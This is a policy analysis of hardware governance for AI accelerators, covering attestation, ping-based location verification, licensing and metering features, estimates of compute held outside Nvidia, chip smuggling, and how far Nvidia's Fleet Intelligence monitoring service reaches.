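# Binding every AI accelerator vendor to a hardware governance regime

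## Accelerators, their makers and the features a regime would require

Hardware governance of AI is a group of proposals for checking or limiting the use of AI through the chips that AI systems run on. Training a leading model uses many thousands of specialised processors for weeks or months, and those processors, unlike data or algorithms, are physical objects that a government can count, track and withhold. Several proposals would build the controls into the product itself. A *governance feature* is a function in a chip, its firmware or its software that lets an outside party check or limit where the chip runs or what it does. Much of the research literature calls these features hardware-enabled mechanisms.

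Most of the engineering work on governance features so far concerns chips from Nvidia, an American company. But Nvidia has competitors, and some of its largest customers design their own chips. A government that wants these features therefore has to ask whether it is enough for only some vendors to include them and, if not, how it could bind the rest.

### Accelerators and the companies that design them

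An accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models, which is mostly multiplying large grids of numbers. A general-purpose processor (CPU) handles varied instructions a few at a time, whereas an accelerator carries out thousands of identical multiplications and additions at once. The best-known kind is the data-centre graphics processing unit, or GPU. Most research on governance features has focused on one GPU, Nvidia's H100, which has 80 billion transistors. Accelerators are a tiny share of all chips made, so a rule aimed at them need not affect phones, cars or washing machines. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023.

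A vendor is the company that designs an accelerator, whether it sells the chip, rents out access to it or keeps it for its own use. There are five kinds of vendor, and a regime has different leverage over each.

- Merchant sellers (Nvidia, AMD and Intel) design accelerators and sell them to outside customers, often abroad. In *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, found that chips from all three already have many of the security functions that governance features would need.
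- Cloud companies with their own chips (Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) design accelerators chiefly for their own data centres. Google's is the tensor processing unit, or TPU. AI developers such as OpenAI have begun chip projects too, and belong here so long as they keep the chips.
- Wafer-scale and startup designers have unusual architectures and small engineering teams. Cerebras, for example, makes one processor out of an entire silicon wafer, where other companies cut the wafer into dozens of chips.
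- Designers in allied countries, such as Rebellions and FuriosaAI in South Korea or Preferred Networks in Japan, answer first to their own governments.
- Designers in rival states (from Washington's point of view, chiefly Huawei and Cambricon in China) have no reason to add a feature because American law requires it.

### From design to data centre

Nvidia designs its GPUs and writes their firmware, the low-level software that starts and runs a chip. It owns no chip factory, so it sends its designs to a foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs. For the most advanced chips, the foundry is nearly always Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which had over 90% of world production as of 2023, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. Samsung and Intel are the other leading manufacturers. A foundry controls what it makes but may not know who the chips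 are for. The CSIS paper also cites an allegation that Huawei obtained more than two million chips from TSMC through front companies.

The bare processor die then goes to advanced packaging, which joins it to stacks of high-bandwidth memory to form a working accelerator. TSMC does much of this packaging itself, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply nearly all of the memory.

Some customers buy directly from Nvidia. Others buy finished servers from builders such as Super Micro, Dell, Lenovo, Gigabyte or HPE, or go through a reseller that has bought from one of a few large distributors, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026). The resellers are numerous, small and spread around the world. Under current US export law, neither Nvidia nor the server builder is liable for what a reseller does with the chips unless it has "knowledge" of a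 planned diversion, and it may not avoid that knowledge by refusing to look. The data-centre operator at the end of the chain has physical possession of the chips and may rent their computing power to someone else.

Nvidia still controls which firmware an H100 will accept after it sells the chip. The manufacturer fuses keys into each H100, and at start-up the chip checks that its firmware carries a valid signature, which only the holder of the signing key can produce. This control is a large part of why most proposals place the duty on the vendor and not on the foundry or the buyer.

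In-house accelerators, which their designers install in their own data centres and do not sell, come from the same few foundries and packaging lines as other accelerators but go straight to their designers without passing through a reseller. Export rules do not apply to them if they stay in the country.

### Attestation

The features that follow all depend on attestation, a signed statement by a device about its identity and the firmware it is running. The manufacturer places a private key in the chip where, if the design holds, the owner cannot read it. On request, the chip computes a short digital fingerprint of its firmware and signs it with the key. A verifier can use the matching public key to confirm that the signature came from that chip, and a list of approved fingerprints to confirm that nobody has altered the firmware. Nvidia offers this today in Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring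 service for data-centre GPUs. A software agent on the customer's machine collects the signed measurements and sends them to an Nvidia server, which compares them with reference values and returns a pass or a fail. The service supports attestation only on Nvidia's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Intel runs its own verification service, but when it checks a server with Nvidia GPUs, it verifies only the CPU's evidence itself and sends the GPU's to Nvidia. Relying on Nvidia's verification is adequate for a customer who wants to know that the hardware is genuine, but it makes it harder for a regulator to check the vendor independently.

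### Location verification

Attestation establishes which chip is replying, and location verification adds a measurement of the response time. A landmark server, a trusted computer at a known place, sends the chip a fresh random challenge over the internet. The chip signs the challenge with its private key and returns it. The server then checks the signature and records how long the exchange took.

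The time sets a limit on the distance. Light in glass fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, roughly two thirds of its speed in a vacuum, and the signal has to travel both ways. For a round trip of $t$ milliseconds, the distance $d$ in kilometres between chip and landmark obeys

$$d \le \frac{200\,t}{2} = 100\,t.$$

A reply after 5 ms puts the chip within 500 km of the landmark. Suppose the landmark is in Kuala Lumpur and, according to its papers, the chip is in Malaysia. The nearest Chinese province, Hainan, is more than 1,500 km away, so a chip in China could not reply over fibre in less than 15 ms, and a faster reply shows that the chip is not there. Detours, congestion and the time the chip needs to sign all lengthen the measurement, so they can only make the chip seem farther away than it is. A dishonest owner can delay a reply but cannot make it arrive sooner than this limit allows.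 A relay in Malaysia would not help, because the signature has to come from the key inside the chip and the detour only adds time. A slow reply does not show whether the chip is in China, and O'Gara and colleagues suggest that a regulator could treat a chip as being in a forbidden place if it cannot rule that out.

The bound has a gap because radio and satellite links carry signals at close to the vacuum speed of light, about 300 km per millisecond. The limit that holds for every kind of link is therefore 150 km per millisecond of round trip. Many schemes replace the bound with an estimate, converting typical internet delays into likely distances and intersecting the circles from several landmarks. This locates a chip more precisely, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, written in support of the US bill of that name, cites a median accuracy of about 60 miles.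 But the estimate has a larger weakness than the bound, because it assumes ordinary, roundabout internet routes. An owner who rents a direct private fibre line can make a chip look closer to a landmark than it is.

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) used the bound alone to test whether round-trip times to a rented cloud machine could exclude 11 false data-centre sites. The test accepted the true site and excluded nine of the false ones, but it could not exclude the other two. The method can rule places out but cannot pinpoint a machine. Of the 169 measuring stations that responded, one gave a physically impossible reading because its operator had registered the wrong position, so a regime would have to verify its measuring stations as well as its chips.

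The method also fails if the owner extracts the private key and loads it into another device that stays in Malaysia while the accelerator leaves. It covers only chips that are installed and online, but smugglers often move chips before anyone has switched them on.

Cost estimates are low but inconsistent. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US think tank, estimates that the whole system would cost under $1 million for several years. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that, at scale, the firmware would cost under $1 million and the landmarks a further $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Either sum is trivial relative to a large vendor's revenue, but the firmware work alone might be a significant expense for a startup.

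Location verification is the most advanced of the governance features. Researchers have built a rudimentary prototype on H100s, and an Nvidia official described a version that times replies to Nvidia-run servers, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said that it would require some overseas AI cloud providers to use Fleet Intelligence to verify which chips they hold and where. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reported that the tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs. Nvidia's technical introduction to Fleet Intelligence describes attestation and a map of machines by enrolled location, but does not mention timing. The tool is on the market, but there is less public documentation of the timing check that would make its location reports hard to fake.

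### Licensing

Location verification only informs. If a chip turns up in the wrong country, somebody still has to act. A licensing feature would act by itself: the chip runs, or runs at full speed, only with a valid cryptographic permit. (This has nothing to do with an export licence, which is a legal document.)

O'Gara and colleagues break the feature into a licence, a meter and a throttle. An issuing authority signs the licence, a small file that allows a named chip a set amount of work, such as a number of clock cycles. The chip checks the signature using the issuer's public key, which it holds in memory that nobody can rewrite. It also checks that the file carries its own device number, which stops one licence from serving many chips, and that the serial number is higher than the last one it accepted, which stops an owner from loading an old licence twice. The meter counts down the allowance,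 and when it runs out the throttle cuts the chip's performance, in one published scheme to 1% of normal. The checking happens inside the chip, which need not report anything about its owner's work. The authority exercises control by declining to issue the next licence.

No accelerator works this way yet. The closest commercial product is Intel On Demand, through which customers buy licences that unlock extra functions on Intel processors. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), an engineering review that rates 20 mechanisms by readiness, places licensing enforced in hardware among those that still need research and development. The difficulty is making the security circuitry withstand tampering by an owner with physical access to the chip. The circuitry itself would need little space. One design in the review scatters 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each with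 fewer than 40,000 transistors and each able to halt a piece of essential circuitry. Together they would take up about 0.5% of an H100's transistors.

In late 2026 the Senate was considering adding the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill. The act would require a way to locate chips, but not to disable them. Bill Foster, an Illinois congressman who co-sponsors it, plans to propose a stricter law in 2027 that would require every advanced chip to verify a licence before it connects, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026).

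### Metering

A metering feature records how much computation a chip has done. The chip counts clock cycles or arithmetic operations in a protected part of its circuitry, signs the total with its private key and sends it to a regulator, an auditor or the other party to an agreement. The total does not reveal what the chip computed.

H100s already count operations, memory accesses and traffic between chips. But Nvidia built those counters for debugging and firmware can access them, so Ansari considers them the cheapest basis for a meter and the weakest against a determined owner. At the more expensive, more secure end, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each accelerator in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, openly designed processor that monitors everything going in and out. Opening the enclosure would wipe the keys.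 This design exists only on paper. Ansari cites an estimate that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms of this sort, and that it would take four more years for enough of the new chips to be in use.

A metered total from one chip is of little use by itself, a problem that the other two features mostly don't have. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required developers to report any model trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. An H100 performs roughly $10^{15}$ operations a second at 16-bit precision, so a single chip at full theoretical speed would take about 3,000 years to reach that threshold, and 100,000 chips would take about 12 days. The regulator therefore has to know which chips worked together and add up their records, and the sum is right only if every chip in the run has a meter. An owner who moves a third of the run to unmetered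 chips reduces the recorded total by a third without tampering with any meter.

### Three aims

Whether partial coverage is enough depends on the feature's purpose, and the answer is quite different for each of the three purposes discussed in the literature.

One purpose is to stop smuggling. In a case CNAS recounts, a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, bought 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre for the inspectors to see and then shipped them to China. Location verification would have revealed that shipment. Because it works on each chip separately, it is useful on one vendor's products even if no other vendor adopts it. But it cannot stop the same smuggler from buying another vendor's chips next time, so the value of partial coverage depends on how good those other chips are and how many he can get.

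Another aim is to limit large training runs. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the agency that runs US export controls, asked for technical ideas to "limit training of large dual-use AI foundation models with capabilities of concern". This calls for meters and licences. Chips outside the scheme matter far more for this aim, because anyone with enough of them can train whatever the rule forbids. That could be a domestic cloud company using its own chips legally, not just a smuggler.

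The most demanding aim is to verify an agreement between states, such as a mutual promise not to train models above some limit. Each government would have to account for the chips its own companies design as well as those it buys, and each would have laboratories capable of attacking the hardware. Each would also have to trust features built by the other side's companies. China's cybersecurity regulator has already questioned Nvidia over whether location features could serve as back doors for the United States, which Nvidia denies. Ansari rates the mechanisms such an agreement would need most, on-chip metering and enforcement built into the hardware, as the least mature.

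## How much AI compute lies outside Nvidia

At the end of 2025, about a third of the world's AI computing capacity was in chips that Nvidia did not design, and Google had designed more than half of that third. A rule against smuggling might still work if it covered only Nvidia's chips, but a limit on large training runs probably would not, because the other chips could have supported about 40 training runs as large as the largest one with a public estimate.

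Nearly all of these numbers are based on *AI Chip Sales*, a public database in which the research institute Epoch AI estimates how many accelerators each large designer has shipped.

### A common unit for unlike chips

Counting chips is misleading because they differ so much in speed. One of Google's cheaper TPUs, the v5e, does about a fifth as much arithmetic per second as an H100, while Nvidia's B300 does two and a half times as much. Epoch AI therefore converts every chip into H100-equivalents (H100e):

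$$\text{H100e} = \text{number of chips} \times \frac{\text{peak 8-bit operations per second of the chip}}{\text{peak 8-bit operations per second of an H100}}$$

Google's TPU v7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e. The formula uses 8-bit numbers because AI companies now widely use them to train and run models. A different bit length would seldom change the ratio much, since most chips run twice as fast when the numbers are half as long.

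The unit compares specifications on paper. Its formula leaves out memory, the links between chips and software quality, which determine how much of the rated speed a real training run gets. The problem is probably worst for Huawei. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) warns that Huawei's rated speeds may not match real performance.

### Estimates by designer

No vendor publishes a full count of its accelerators, so the numbers have to be estimated. For Nvidia and AMD, Epoch AI's *Methodology* takes reported revenue, splits it among chip models using remarks from earnings calls, and divides by an estimated price for each model. Google buys its TPUs through Broadcom, which turns Google's designs into physical layouts and places the orders with TSMC. Broadcom's AI chip revenue for 2024 was $12.2 billion, about two thirds of it from custom accelerators. Subtracting Meta's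 spending leaves roughly $7 billion to $7.5 billion for Google, and dividing that by the estimated price of a TPU gives the number of chips. The main evidence for Amazon is a single company disclosure, and for Huawei it is conflicting analysts' estimates.

The table combines these estimates. The Nvidia, AMD and Huawei rows are sums of the quarterly figures that Epoch AI published in January 2026.

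| Designer | Capacity shipped (million H100e) | Range | Counted up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 11.4 | 9.6–13.4 | late October 2025 |
| Google | almost 4 | 3.1–4.5 | end of 2025 |
| Amazon | about 1.0 | 0.9–1.2 | early 2026 |
| AMD | 1.0 | 0.7–1.4 | September 2025 |
| Huawei | 0.7 | 0.6–0.9 | end of 2025 |
| Cambricon | 0.04 | none published | end of 2025 |
| Microsoft, Meta, Intel, Cerebras and others | no separate estimates | together probably under 2 | early 2026 |

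Google's range is a published confidence interval. The ranges for Nvidia, AMD and Huawei are wider than a true 90% interval because they add up the low and high ends of many smaller intervals, which assumes that all the errors go in the same direction. Amazon's range allows for a 10% error in the count of its main chip and for wide uncertainty about its older chips.

The five named designers other than Nvidia account for about 6.7 million H100e (range roughly 5 to 8 million). Epoch AI estimates the total for all six at about 20 million, which leaves around 13 million for Nvidia, including the last two months of 2025.

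Two company disclosures help show how reliable the rows are. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that by October 2025 the company had shipped four million Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) and three million newer Blackwell chips outside China. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Using Huang's numbers would raise Nvidia's total by about 0.9 million H100e, or 8%. Epoch AI's estimate for Amazon was much less accurate. In January 2026, working largely from evidence about Amazon's data centres and from analysts' remarks, Epoch AI estimated that there were 2.5 million Trainium2 chips. A month later Amazon announced that it had 1.4 million. This suggests that an outside estimate for a company that doesn't sell its chips can be wrong by a factor of nearly two.

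The last row of the table is mostly guesswork. Meta has deployed "hundreds of thousands" of its own accelerators, but most are probably older models with a small fraction of an H100's speed. Microsoft has published little about its Maia chips. Intel aimed to sell 200,000 to 250,000 Gaudi 3 chips in 2025, each roughly equal to an H100 on paper, but it probably missed that target, since it later wrote off $361 million of Gaudi-related inventory. There is hardly any public information on shipments by Cerebras and SambaNova. Groq, another startup, expected $500 million of revenue in 2025 before Nvidia absorbed much of the company. Epoch AI judges that all of these together hold less than 10% of world capacity, based partly on the supply of memory and packaging and partly on the reasoning that a designer as large as AMD would be hard to miss.

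All of these figures are already old, so the 6.7 million is best read as a minimum. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom shipped TPUs totaling 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the second. Together, those shipments equaled about 75% of Google's entire stock at the end of 2025. New designers are appearing as well. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reported that Broadcom has started shipping OpenAI's first chip, and Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4* quoted Broadcom's chief executive as saying that shipments of Meta's custom chips were rising too.

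### Revenue, shipments and stock

Nvidia's market share depends heavily on the measure. In the third quarter of 2025, the last with complete data for every designer in the January table, Nvidia accounted for 77% of accelerator spending, 61% of new computing capacity and 38% of chips. Correcting for Amazon's later disclosure raises these shares to about 79%, 64% and 42%.

The gap between spending and capacity comes from prices. Dividing Epoch AI's estimated price for each chip by its capacity gives the cost of one H100-equivalent:

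| Chip | Estimated price | H100e per chip | Price per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B300 | $43,000 | 2.53 | about $17,000 |
| AMD MI350X | $23,500 | 2.33 | about $10,000 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | $4,000 | 0.67 | about $5,900 |
| Google TPU v6e | $4,100 | 0.93 | about $4,400 |

The Nvidia and AMD prices are what customers pay, including the vendor's profit. Nvidia spends about $6,400 to make a B200 and sells it for around $37,000. The Google and Amazon prices are what those companies pay their suppliers, because until 2026 they had no outside buyers for the chips themselves. These in-house accelerators therefore count for little or nothing in a comparison of vendors' revenue. Nvidia has four fifths of the market, but binding it would cover a share of the compute about 15 percentage points smaller.

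Suppliers' accounts help only partly. Broadcom's AI chip revenue reached $16.7 billion in its third fiscal quarter of 2026, more than triple that of a year earlier, according to Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027*. But that total includes networking equipment and chips for customers other than Google.

Shares of shipments and stock also differ because the stock includes chips shipped in earlier years. The estimates don't subtract chips that owners have retired, because most of the chips are so new. A designer that is gaining market share therefore has a larger share of new shipments than of the stock. In the January table, Google had 13% of new capacity in early 2024 and 20% in the third quarter of 2025, but 17% of the accumulated total. Its share of shipments may have levelled off since, because TPU shipments grew about 2.5-fold between the third quarters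 of 2025 and 2026, the same yearly growth rate that Epoch AI reports for the whole market.

At that growth rate, designers would sell around 25 million H100e in 2026, up from over 10 million in 2025 and more than in all previous years combined. A rule that applied only to new chips would therefore cover most of the world's capacity about a year after it took effect, if it applied to all vendors.

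Binding Nvidia does not cover all of its chips either. Nvidia's monitoring service can attest only Blackwell and later chips, which make up 6.4 million of the 11.4 million H100e in the table, and older chips make up the other 5 million.

### How many training runs the other chips could support

The largest training run with a published estimate from Epoch AI is that of Grok 4, a model that the company xAI released in July 2025. It took about $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations. An H100 performs at most about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and a well-managed run uses perhaps 40% of that. Over 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, one chip contributes

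$$989 \times 10^{12} \times 0.4 \times 7.8 \times 10^{6} \approx 3.1 \times 10^{21} \text{ operations.}$$

The number of chips needed is then

$$\frac{5 \times 10^{26}}{3.1 \times 10^{21}} \approx 160{,}000.$$

Dividing 6.7 million by 160,000 gives about 41 simultaneous runs of this size, or 33 to 49 across the range of estimates. Google's chips could support about 25, Amazon's and AMD's six each, and Huawei's four.

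There appears to be no public estimate of the training compute for the closed frontier models of 2026, and some may be much larger than Grok 4. Epoch AI finds that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace a tenfold increase takes about 17 months, so a run of $5 \times 10^{27}$ operations, ten times Grok 4's, would come around the end of 2026. Such a run would need 1.6 million H100e for 90 days. The chips outside Nvidia could support four such runs, and Google alone could support two.

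Several of the assumptions make the estimate of 41 runs too high. Most of these chips are busy serving users and could not all switch to training. They belong to different companies, and chips from different designers are hard to combine in one run. Utilisation could also be well below 40% on hardware with less mature software, and at 20% the estimate falls to 20 runs. Other assumptions make the estimate too low. A run could need half as many chips if it used 8-bit arithmetic throughout, or if the developer were willing to wait 180 days.

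The chips also have to be connected, which usually means having them at one site or a few. Amazon has enough Trainium2 chips at its data centre in New Carlisle, Indiana, to do four runs of Grok 4's size at once. The site, which Amazon built for the AI company Anthropic, has a capacity of about 700,000 H100e. A run ten times larger than Grok 4's would occupy all of it for about seven months.

By the same calculation, a training limit would have to cover more than 99% of the world's 20 million H100e to leave too few chips outside the regime for one 90-day run of Grok 4's size. To rule out a run ten times larger, it would have to cover 92%. Covering only Nvidia's chips would reach about 65%.

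### Frontier models trained on other chips

The compute outside Nvidia matters more because it can be used to train leading models, as Google has done for years. Its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, trains and runs its models on TPUs, which makes the Gemini family the clearest example of frontier models trained on non-Nvidia hardware.

Anthropic's Claude models were probably trained partly on Amazon's Trainium chips and Google's TPUs. Anthropic owns very little hardware and rents most of its computing power for training and inference from Amazon and Google, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Amazon expanded production of Trainium2 largely for Anthropic, the chip's only large outside user. But Epoch AI also lists Anthropic as the current user of Colossus 1, a data centre that xAI filled with Nvidia GPUs. These sources do not show how much of any one model's training ran on each of the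 three kinds of chip.

There is weaker evidence that frontier models are trained on other designers' chips. OpenAI gets most of its computing power from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Nvidia supplied most of the capacity of at least the first two. OpenAI's own chip has only begun to ship. Meta and Microsoft bought most of AMD's accelerators, if 2024 estimates cited in Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its ownership data still hold, but these purchases do not show that anyone trained a frontier model on the chips. The nominal capacity of TPUs and Trainium can therefore be taken fairly seriously as training capacity, while that of AMD, Intel and Huawei chips should be discounted more.

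### Smuggled chips

Where smuggling estimates and reports identify the chip designer, it is Nvidia. Epoch AI cites an estimate by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist that over 100,000 Nvidia A100s and H100s reached China in 2024. It also cites several reports of Nvidia shipments through 2025 worth billions of dollars in total. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, but customs records of servers do not show who designed the accelerators inside. Huawei's alleged orders at TSMC were a different kind of evasion, which a location feature in finished American accelerators would not have detected.

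Epoch AI estimates that a total of 660,000 H100e was smuggled into China through 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. This is about 3% of the world's stock, but China's legally acquired chips were only slightly over 5%, or roughly 1.1 million H100e. Smuggling may therefore have increased Chinese capacity by more than half. On the assumptions above, 660,000 H100e would be enough for four training runs of Grok 4's size.

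The absence of other vendors from these cases is weak evidence about what smugglers would do if Nvidia's chips became hard to smuggle. Until 2026, nobody could buy a TPU or a Trainium chip from a reseller, because Google and Amazon kept them. AMD sold its chips, but a few large American companies took most of them. Smugglers had little reason to look for a substitute while Nvidia's better-supported chips were available.

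At first, smugglers would have had limited scope to switch from Nvidia to other chips. To replace all 660,000 H100e, they would have needed about 65% of the capacity that AMD sold worldwide from the start of 2024 to September 2025. A scheme covering Nvidia alone could have meaningfully reduced smuggling in those years. Switching becomes easier as AMD's output grows and Google's TPUs become available to outside customers.

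### Who holds the uncovered chips

For a limit on training, who owns the non-Nvidia compute matters as much as how much there is. Google and Amazon hold about three quarters of it. If Meta and Microsoft have most of AMD's chips, these four American companies together hold well over four fifths. Ownership of all AI compute, including Nvidia's, is becoming more concentrated. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

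Because so few companies are involved, this gap is easier to find, and there is less excuse for leaving it open. The American government knows who these companies are and could question them directly, whereas it may never learn the name of a smuggler's shell company. But they are also among the few organisations that could afford a training run above the limit. A regime that metered Nvidia's customers and exempted Google would leave out the company with the most AI compute in the world, about a quarter of the total.

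Other developers can use the uncovered chips without owning them. Anthropic already does so through Amazon's and Google's clouds, and SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, reported that Anthropic would take at least a million TPUs as Google opened sales to outside customers. Chinese companies also rent computing power abroad, which ownership figures do not show. Renting matters enough that Epoch AI began publishing separate estimates of chip use by leading developers in September 2026, in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. A regulator enforcing a training limit would need to know who owns each cluster and who is running what on it.

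If the United States and China agreed to meter only Nvidia's chips, both countries would still have large amounts of unmetered compute. Google's unmetered TPUs would amount to nearly four times all the compute that Chinese companies have legally acquired. About two thirds of that Chinese compute would also be unmetered, because it comes from Huawei and Cambricon chips.

Market estimates are also too imprecise to verify such an agreement. Epoch AI's first estimate for Amazon's Trainium2 was too high by about 700,000 H100 equivalents, enough for more than four training runs the size of Grok 4's. The US Commerce Department put Huawei's 2025 production at 200,000 chips, while Epoch AI puts it at 800,000, though the lower figure may count only chips made entirely in China. To rule out even one hidden training run, each government would need production records from the other side's vendors or meters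 in their chips.

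## What Nvidia can achieve by acting alone

Nvidia designed about 65% of the world's AI computing capacity, so it could close a large part of the gap without any new law. On 30 November 2026 it announced that specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to run its monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence. The service should make honest customers easier to audit. But according to Nvidia's manuals, it doesn't verify the chip locations that customers report, and it currently monitors about 1% of the chips Nvidia has sold.

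Nvidia introduced the requirement in stages. In December 2025 it described the software as an optional service that customers would install themselves, and said its GPUs contain no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors. The service became generally available, free of charge, on 11 May 2026. In November, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, Bloomberg reported that cloud companies in Southeast Asia would have to enrol before they could become official Nvidia Cloud Partners. The announcement at the end of that month extended the requirement to "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, anywhere outside the United States. It may not apply to all of them. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports no exceptions, but CBS News wrote that Nvidia would require it of "some"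 overseas providers.

### From the server to the dashboard

A customer installs an agent, a small background program, on each server that holds Nvidia GPUs. The customer then gets a token from Nvidia's website and runs a command that uses the token to connect the agent to Nvidia's service. The agent checks that the server has a supported GPU and a recent enough driver, although Nvidia's command reference, *Usage*, lists an option to enrol even if the check fails.

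From then on the agent streams telemetry: temperature, power draw, memory use, errors and how busy each chip is. In a sample configuration from Nvidia, it collects measurements every two minutes and updates the inventory every five. The operator can change both intervals. The agent only reads data, so it cannot slow a chip down or switch it off. Nvidia publishes the source code so that customers can see what data leaves their data centre. Most of the telemetry has an ordinary commercial use, such as finding a failing GPU before it ruins a training run.

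Once a day, or on request, the service also checks the integrity of each GPU that supports attestation. Support depends on the chip's generation:

| Generation | Examples | Telemetry | Attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ampere | A100 | yes | no |
| Ada Lovelace | L40, L40S | yes | no |
| Hopper | H100, H200 | yes | no |
| Blackwell | B200, B300 | yes | yes |
| Vera Rubin | Rubin GPUs | yes | yes |

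For the three older generations, the service relies entirely on the agent's report, and the agent runs on a server that the customer controls. Because the code is public, a dishonest customer could in principle alter the agent so that it keeps reporting an H100 the customer has sold. This would be much harder with a Blackwell chip, which has to sign its own measurements.

### Where the location comes from

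According to Nvidia's manuals, customers who enrol a server in Fleet Intelligence can give it a "compute zone", which is the name of a site, and the dashboard groups machines under that name. This is simpler than the system described in press reports, which estimates location from network delays. A server whose agent supplies no zone appears as "Unassigned", according to Nvidia's *Inventory*. Since version 1.4.2 of the service, the zone can come only from the agent, which runs on the customer's own machine.

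A customer that moved a Blackwell server from Malaysia to Shanghai could therefore leave the old name in place. The server would still pass its daily integrity check because its firmware would be genuine. Nvidia would see the internet address the messages came from, but the agent can send its traffic through a proxy, an intermediate computer that might still be in Malaysia. Data centres often have good reasons to use one. Nvidia may also compare addresses or time replies by a method it has not published, in which case outsiders cannot judge how easy it would be to fool.

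Adding a timing check looks fairly easy. The agent already contacts an Nvidia server for a nonce (a one-time random number), and Blackwell chips can already sign their replies. Nvidia would still have to time the exchange and set up landmark servers. Version 1.5 records network delay between the agent and the service, but for troubleshooting. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* argues that Nvidia would need only a firmware update, since the chips already have the hardware to communicate.

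In September 2026 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compared ways of verifying where chips are and favoured two methods, physical inspection and timing replies, which it calls ping-based verification. It found timing more cost-effective, but concluded that the best system would probably combine it with a few inspections. Nvidia plans to keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery. But an inspection only shows where a chip was on one day, so it would not have caught the smuggler who shipped 2,400 chips from Malaysia to China after showing them to inspectors. Timing can be repeated every day after the inspectors leave.

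An export official mostly needs to know which country a chip is in, so the location check would not need to be very precise. According to Infobae, Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that Fleet Intelligence could indicate the country, but did not say whether the tool would work against smuggling.

### What an export auditor would see

Nvidia presents the tool as a way for customers to show auditors from BIS, the US export-control agency, which chips they have and where. The closest thing to an audit document in its manuals is an inventory report. Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence* release notes say that a customer can request this report as a PDF, which Nvidia signs with its own certificate. Judging by the dashboard, the report might show which GPUs each server contains, which firmware they run, whether they passed the latest integrity check, when the server last reported and which compute zone the customer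 gave it. The signature would prove that the report came from Nvidia's service and had not been edited since, but not that the compute zone was true.

The report would be most useful for finding missing chips. BIS could compare it with Nvidia's shipping records and ask about any chip that had never enrolled or had stopped reporting. But an operator can stop the agent with one command and disconnect it from the service with another, and Nvidia lists retiring a machine and fixing login problems among the normal reasons to disconnect. A chip that isn't reporting could therefore be in Shenzhen or under repair, and BIS would have to send someone to find out. The comparison also depends on accurate serial numbers, and Nvidia had to fix an error in an earlier version that gave duplicate serial numbers for some GB200 chips.

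It is unclear how much of this data Nvidia examines. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance* cites a TechCrunch report that Fleet Intelligence does not provide data directly to Nvidia and cannot identify smuggled chips by itself. But Nvidia's *Troubleshooting* guide confirms that Nvidia hosts the service, so the data does reach its computers. Both statements could be true if Nvidia stores the data for its customers and has agreed not to examine it. In that case, a chip could stop reporting and Nvidia would not investigate unless the customer or BIS asked it to. A regulator relying on the service would want the rules to give it the right to see that data.

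### The share of chips covered

Nvidia says that the tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Jensen Huang's figures put shipments of Hopper and Blackwell chips outside China at seven million by October 2025, which gives

$$\frac{100{,}000}{7{,}000{,}000} \approx 1.4\%.$$

The true share is probably lower, because the seven million figure excludes older chips and more than a year of later sales. Measuring computing power instead of counting chips roughly corrects for this. Nvidia's chips amounted to around 13 million H100e at the end of 2025. If Nvidia kept its share of the 25 million H100e that designers were on course to sell in 2026, its total would have reached about 27 million by the end of November. The monitored chips would then make up about 0.4% of that capacity if they were all H100s and 0.9% if they were all B300s.

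Nvidia itself operates more GPUs than that. It says its cloud service, DGX Cloud, has "hundreds of thousands". Smugglers may also have moved more computing power than the tool monitors. The estimated 660,000 H100e smuggled into China through 2025 is more than twice the capacity of 100,000 B300s.

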